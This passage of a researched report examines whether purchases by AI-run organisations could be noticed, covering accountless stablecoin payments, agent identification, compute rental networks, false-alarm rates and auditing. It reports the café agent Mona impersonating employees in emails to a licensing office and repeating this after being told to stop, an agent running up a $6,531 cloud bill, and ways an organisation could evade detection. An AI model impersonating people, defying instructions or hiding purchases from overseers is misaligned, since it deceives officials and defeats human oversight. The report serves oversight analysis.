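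Models also seem to lean toward stablecoins when given the choice. Wu cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute experiment that gave 36 models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. For payments, the models chose stablecoins 53% of the time. The institute promotes Bitcoin, but this result didn't favor it.

A protocol called x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, builds such payments into ordinary web requests. Its name comes from a long-unused web status code, 402, meaning "payment required". A purchase works like this:

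1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a piece of data or an answer from a model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and the wallet address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with the secret key of its wallet and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The seller, or a go-between called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain, the shared public record of transactions.
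5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

The agent doesn't register or give a name. The seller learns a wallet address and an internet address. Somebody may have identified the buyer earlier, when it exchanged ordinary money for stablecoins, but an agent that earns stablecoins by selling services could skip that exchange.

The payment company Stripe has a scheme that keeps the bank involved. A person with a saved card gives an agent a token that can charge the card, but only at one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. The agent places the order, and the card can still be traced to its holder.

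| Way of paying | Who has identified the buyer | Who can block the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company card | The bank that issued it | The bank, the card network or the seller |
| Limited card token held by an agent | The bank that issued the card | The same parties, and the cardholder |
| Stablecoin from the buyer's own wallet | Perhaps the exchange that sold the coins | The issuer, if it has already frozen the wallet |
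| Bitcoin from the buyer's own wallet | Perhaps the exchange that sold the coins | The seller, by declining it |

Nobody outside the industry has a good measure of how much agents spend, and Wu says the data needed to assess these developments barely exist. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that a growing share of those published between December 2024 and July 2025 let the AI carry out transactions instead of only reading information. The classification relies on the publishers' descriptions and doesn't show whether anyone used the tools.

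The biggest cloud companies bill customers through accounts, but several smaller networks sell time on other people's machines for cryptocurrency. On some, such as Akash, a buyer needs only a wallet to place an order. The more important question is whether a buyer can get enough compute this way, since these networks are small. Wu reports that Akash took about $1 million in rental revenue in the first quarter of 2025. At $5 per chip-hour, that would have paid for about 93 H100s running continuously, so an organisation that wanted a few dozen chips would have been one of its largest customers. Bittensor, a bigger network that sells the output of AI models among other things, took $43 million in the first quarter of 2026.

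Advertised capacity can also mislead a buyer. Another network, io.net, listed 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. Old registrations and fake ones from an attack in 2024 had inflated the total.

### A public ledger and a power to freeze

Outsiders can get records of stablecoin payments more easily than any other record in digital trade. Anyone can read the amount, the time and both wallet addresses on a public blockchain, without asking a company or a court. An x402 seller also tells every potential customer which address to pay. A researcher could collect these addresses, add up each seller's earnings and count the wallets that paid, much as Risinger and Hilgenstock did for Russia's imports.

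Unlike customs data, a cryptocurrency ledger contains neither names nor descriptions of what the buyer got. A buyer can also create a new wallet for each purchase at almost no cost. But the buyer must fund each wallet, and if the money all comes from the same place, an investigator may be able to link them. Criminals use mixing services, which pool many people's coins, to break that link.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the USDC in any wallet, wherever in the world the owner is, a power no customs office has. It did so in August 2022 to wallets that the US Treasury had sanctioned for their connection with Tornado Cash, a mixing service. Because stablecoins have few large issuers, they come closer to a chokepoint than Bitcoin, which has no issuer that a government could order to freeze funds.

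But freezing works only on a wallet that somebody has already identified as suspect. An x402 payment is usually complete within seconds, and Wu points out that blockchain transfers cannot be reversed. If the issuer acts a day later, the organisation loses only what is left in the wallet and keeps what it bought. An agent that holds only a few dollars in each wallet has little to lose, whereas the card networks' threats were so effective against spam sellers because those sellers feared losing $1 million in withheld takings.

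### Identifying the agent

Wu notes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for the actions of an AI agent it deploys. The difficult case is an agent from an anonymous developer, running on machines that no single company controls and buying from sellers around the world.

Proposals for agent identification aim to make such purchases traceable to a named party again. In a typical design, the agent's operator registers a cryptographic key in a directory. The agent signs its requests with the key, and a website can check the signature against the directory to see who is responsible. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, already supports such signatures for automated visitors. It has also worked with Coinbase on x402, so a site could in principle request both a signature and a payment from an agent.

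A signature is only as informative as the directory's checks on who registers. If a shell company can register, the seller learns its name but not who is behind it, as with the trading companies in Dubai that received the centrifuge parts. A directory could require the same proof of identity that banks require, or that data centres need from large customers renting restricted chips, but this would bring back the paperwork that accountless payment was meant to avoid.

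Identity checks also depend on agents carrying identification. On RentAHuman, even jobs posted through software carried the label "human". An operator that wants to stay hidden can leave out the signature and have its agent use an ordinary web browser. Sellers could turn away unsigned visitors, but some of those visitors are people, and the sellers would lose business to competitors who accept them.

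The spam sellers' honest business codes suggest that penalties can make businesses label payments accurately. Visa could fine the sellers' banks, and the banks could close the sellers' accounts, so lying was riskier than telling the truth. A card network could likewise add a field for automated purchases and penalise businesses that left it blank. Enforcement would be much weaker for stablecoin payments, because an issuer can freeze a wallet but has no contract with the person using it. Even for card payments, the field would show only how someone placed the order, so an employee who typed in the company's card number on an AI system's instructions could truthfully leave it blank.

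## At what scale would an AI-run organisation's purchases be noticed?

Even if every card payment showed that software had placed the order, this would rarely make anyone suspicious, because buying compute is legal and common. A hospital, a games studio and an AI-run organisation can all rent the same 16 chips for lawful reasons. Centrifuge parts, by contrast, were rare and their use was suspect. Hardly anyone needs 10,000 centrifuges, and Libya had not declared that it was building any, so once experts recognised the parts, the order itself was evidence of a secret programme.

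A purchase of compute looks odd only when it doesn't fit the buyer, as when a five-person accountancy firm starts renting hundreds of chips. To spot this, someone has to know what the buyer says it does and how much compute that kind of business normally buys, but hardly anyone has a good baseline for normal purchases.

### Who knows what is normal?

Electricity companies have a baseline for homes because most homes use similar amounts. Parshall describes how a utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in homes in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. In Russia, inspectors visit flats that use more than 30–40% of their building's electricity.

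Businesses differ much more than homes do. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents, but it may know little about the customer's business beyond what was written on a form. The tax office knows what business the customer has declared, but it normally sees the cloud bill only as part of a yearly total.

Normal use is also changing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Some of that came from new customers, but a provider that investigated every customer whose bill had tripled would still have had many to investigate. The price of renting an H100 also rose by 40%, so a customer's bill could grow while its use stayed the same. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the price of model use daily, which could help separate changes in price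 from changes in use, but it can't show how much use is normal for a particular kind of customer, such as an accountancy firm.

### From an API account to 20,000 chips

The chance of being noticed depends heavily on size, so the table prices a few examples at current rates. Specialised AI cloud companies were charging an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 chip in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges $5.97 for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The table uses $2.74 and $5.97 as the low and high prices and assumes that the chips run all month.

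| Size | Monthly cost | Average electricity use | Legal thresholds | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm using API access | About $3,000 | About 2 kW, at the provider's site | None | The model provider; the bank |
| 16 H100s | $32,000–70,000 | 26 kW | None in US law; the strictest treaty proposal would start monitoring here | The cloud provider; the bank; perhaps the utility, if the firm owns the chips |
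| 760 H100s | $1.5–3.3 million | 1.2 MW | The November 2026 rule, for customers based in the listed countries or owned from there | The provider's sales and credit staff; the bank |
| 20,000 H100s | $40–87 million | 32 MW | The same rule, at 26 times its threshold | The provider's management; lenders; the utility and satellites, if the firm has its own site |

The API figure is the roughest. It comes from a Stockholm café managed by an AI agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, its bill for tokens, the pieces of text by which model providers charge, is at least as large as its revenue. If ten sales bring in $100 a day, which is a guess, an equal token bill would be about $3,000 a month. A busier firm could easily spend ten times as much. At $2.74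 an hour, $3,000 would rent about one and a half H100s for the month, so the firm's requests probably use no more electricity than two American homes.

This firm would not cross any threshold, and its computing would leave no physical trace. Its model provider would have a detailed record of the firm's decisions, but a $3,000 bill would give the provider no reason to examine it.

Sixteen H100s would cost the firm about as much as a few skilled employees might. That could be its largest expense, but for the provider it would be a routine order.

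At 760 H100s the November rule's threshold comes into play, but a facility of that size would still be hard to see from above. Each chip accounts for about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling:

760 × 1.6 kW ≈ 1.2 MW

A site with 760 H100s would draw about an eighth of the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can readily find a facility. Reaching that level would take roughly 6,000 H100s. An operator with between 760 and 6,000 chips may therefore need a licence to serve a listed customer, but the authorities would have to learn about the customer from records or an informant.

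A firm with 20,000 chips of its own would find it much harder to avoid notice. Parshall estimates that it would need at least 4,000 square metres for the hardware and another 1,000 for cooling. It could share a meter with a larger electricity user, but that user would have to average at least 150 megawatts for the chips to stay below a fifth of its load. Only about 50 industrial sites in the US use that much, and most are well-documented places such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories. About half of these sites generate their own power, but the government collects monthly figures on that too.

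If the firm rented the 20,000 chips instead, they might take up less than 2% of a site like Colossus 2. But the provider's management would certainly know about a customer paying $40 million a month, and would probably have negotiated the price. Management would want to know whether the firm could pay, but might not care whether people or software ran the firm.

### Why most alarms would be false

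Suppose a provider did build a test for customers whose purchases don't fit their business. The numbers here are invented. The provider has a million business customers, and 1 in 10,000 has "drifted", meaning its AI systems have started buying compute for something outside the declared business. The test catches 95% of drifted customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

There are 100 drifted customers, and the test catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 customers. The share of alarms that are right is

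95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

The provider would have to investigate more than 100 customers to find one that had drifted. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the work would occupy five or six people for a year, and nearly all the customers they contacted would have done nothing wrong.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the last five drifted customers. If the test wrongly flagged 1 customer in 10,000, almost half its alarms would be right. Real tests raise far more false alarms than that. Rahman and Tajdari's program for recognising AI training wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, and training is much better defined than drift.

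The problem is more manageable among large customers because there are few of them. If the same provider had 200 customers renting more than 760 chips each, the original test would produce about two false alarms. Most alarms would still be false, assuming large customers drift no more often than small ones, but someone could phone both customers the same afternoon.

### What AI-run shops have bought

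A few businesses already let AI systems make most of their purchases. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 and gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, a company card and $100,000. By September $60,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of tokens, according to the SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

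The shop's stock was unremarkable. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna listed tea, chocolate, art prints and tungsten cubes that cost $162 and sold for $225. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) found that little apart from its manager distinguished the shop from others in the area.

It isn't clear how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says that no human approved that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, and Luna told Sherwood News that an Andon Labs employee handled approvals on "certain things". One of the shop's clerks said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Since these accounts from inside the shop differ on who is in charge, a supplier such as a tea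 wholesaler is unlikely to know.

According to Luna, Andon Labs also provides all the computing. A language model may be wrong about its own setup, but if this is right, someone who checked the shop's suppliers would find sellers of goods such as tea and candles but no sign of AI, because the model's use would be recorded in Andon Labs' name. An AI-run organisation could similarly have a parent company or a contractor buy its compute.

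The Stockholm café opened the same month, with Mona running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. By May the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to the Associated Press (2026). Andon Labs hoped much of the spending had gone on one-off setup costs.

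Some of Mona's orders were clearly mistakes. Landymore lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona lost track of earlier orders because it could consider only a limited amount of text at once. Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

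The baristas were well placed to notice unusual orders, since they knew what the café served and could see the boxes. A wholesaler would have had little reason to question an order for gloves. In San Francisco, too, it was a person at Andon Labs who asked why Luna kept reordering bottled water when the shop had a tap. An organisation that bought only compute would receive no physical deliveries for anyone to notice.

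The café's paperwork revealed less about the AI's role than the shelf did. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that all the café's workers were formally employees of Andon Labs. Mona, the AI agent, also emailed the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

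These shops were experiments that their owner watched closely. Later businesses may get less attention. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, so that other people could have agents run theirs, with access to banking, email and a phone.

### The $6,531 bill

The clearest evidence on unplanned spending comes from an accident. In May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident first-hand from the hobbyists' side. The agent called itself "a friendly AI agent" and said its user wanted an index of the network before an AWS key expired the following week. Within hours, people in the network's chat room were worried about what the index would involve.

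The agent's user had given it full access to an AWS account. The agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and then kept rerunning its setup instructions, which created more copies. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the user found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

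The hobbyists noticed the agent first because it had asked them for something. They could not see what it was spending, and its user, who could have, apparently wasn't checking.

InfoQ also describes a theft in which attackers obtained the AWS keys of a three-person agency that normally paid $10–15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in Claude charges in one day. That was about a thousand times the agency's usual monthly bill, so almost any comparison with past spending would have shown that something was wrong. Here too, though, the first warning was the card charge.

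The delay is partly technical. AWS logs the start of a new server within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in its billing data, which automatic budget limits rely on. Customers that set an alert for new servers can therefore catch a runaway agent much sooner than those that set an alert for spending. Customers can also block their agents from renting expensive machines.

Both cases were easy to recognise because the spending came all at once. At October's average price, $6,531 would rent 16 H100s for about six days. A firm whose agent added one chip a month would take more than a year to reach 16, and each bill would look much like the last.

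### When no person reads the bill

The card charge was useful because a person saw it and knew it was wrong. An AI-run organisation might leave that check to software. AWS already sells an AI agent that looks for unusual costs and prepares spending reports, and Workday, a business software company, says the agent has replaced hours of manual work each month. Software could also check the bank statement. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) announces a service from the financial company Meow that lets an agent open an account, issue cards and send money.

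Software could review bills better than a busy manager, because it can check every line within minutes instead of waiting until the end of the month. But it needs to be independent of whatever made the purchase. If the same agent orders the chips and reviews the invoice, it will probably find the invoice correct, since the invoice would accurately list what it ordered. Even a separate agent may miss a problem if it bases its estimate of normal spending on the purchasing agent's forecasts.

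A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A card with a $5,000 limit would have stopped the DN42 payment, though AWS might still have demanded the money. But as a business grows, someone has to raise the limit, and the agent would make the request.

### Auditors and company filings

If the organisation had an auditor, the auditor would eventually read the bills, but many small private companies don't need an audit. An auditor checks whether the company received what it paid for, whether someone with authority approved it, and whether the accounts are accurate. An AI system that rented real chips within its spending authority would pass these checks.

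Auditors also concentrate on amounts large enough to mislead investors. A common starting point for that threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $5 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million. Renting 16 H100s for a year costs about $384,000 at October's average price. An auditor could find an unexplained rental of that size in a sample of invoices, but would not be looking for it.

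Filings by listed companies can reveal more than the companies intended. When Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026, it left the price blank. Wise (2026, *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*) worked out from a footnote that the board had valued the stock at about $71.43 a share roughly a month earlier. An analyst might similarly use a note on rental commitments to estimate how much compute a company had under contract.

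The supplier's filing could be more useful than the buyer's. An American listed company has to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, although accounting rules don't require it to name the customer. A customer renting 20,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour would pay about $480 million a year, so any listed provider with revenue below $4.8 billion would have to disclose that it had such a customer. But the customer could avoid this disclosure by renting from Amazon, for which $480 million is a tiny share of revenue.

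A company also publishes its annual accounts weeks or months after the year ends, and by then a customer that rented compute by the hour may have finished and left.

### A buyer with nothing to hide

All of these methods rely on spotting purchases that don't fit the buyer's stated business, but an AI-run organisation may not make any. A company that tells its cloud provider it runs AI agents, and then rents chips to run them, is doing what it said. If the agents later start pursuing something their owners never wanted, they could use the same chips, and the invoices would stay the same.

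One reply is that nobody needs to detect honest purchases, and that records of them become useful if the organisation's behaviour changes. If a customer has rented 16 chips for two years, it can misuse those 16 without anyone noticing, but a jump to 2,000 would stand out against its past orders. This works only if someone compares the new order with the old ones, and if the organisation has not spread its orders among providers or increased them gradually.

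Regulators could strengthen the baseline by asking every large customer to state in advance what it expects to use and for what purpose, much as customs offices require a declaration for all cargo. A customer could still give a generous estimate, but a named person would have to sign it.

The signature could also make evasion less attractive. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational evader goes ahead only if

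chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from evasion is nine times the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 90% of evaders to deter them. A customer that risks only its cloud account has so little to lose that almost no realistic detection rate would deter it. If a false declaration is a crime, the penalty is much larger, so a lower detection rate can deter the customer.

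But the formula assumes that whoever decides to evade also bears the penalty. In an AI-run organisation, a human director would sign the declaration and face prosecution, while software decided how to use the chips. The threat of prosecution might not influence the software, but it would give the director a strong reason to find out what the software was buying.
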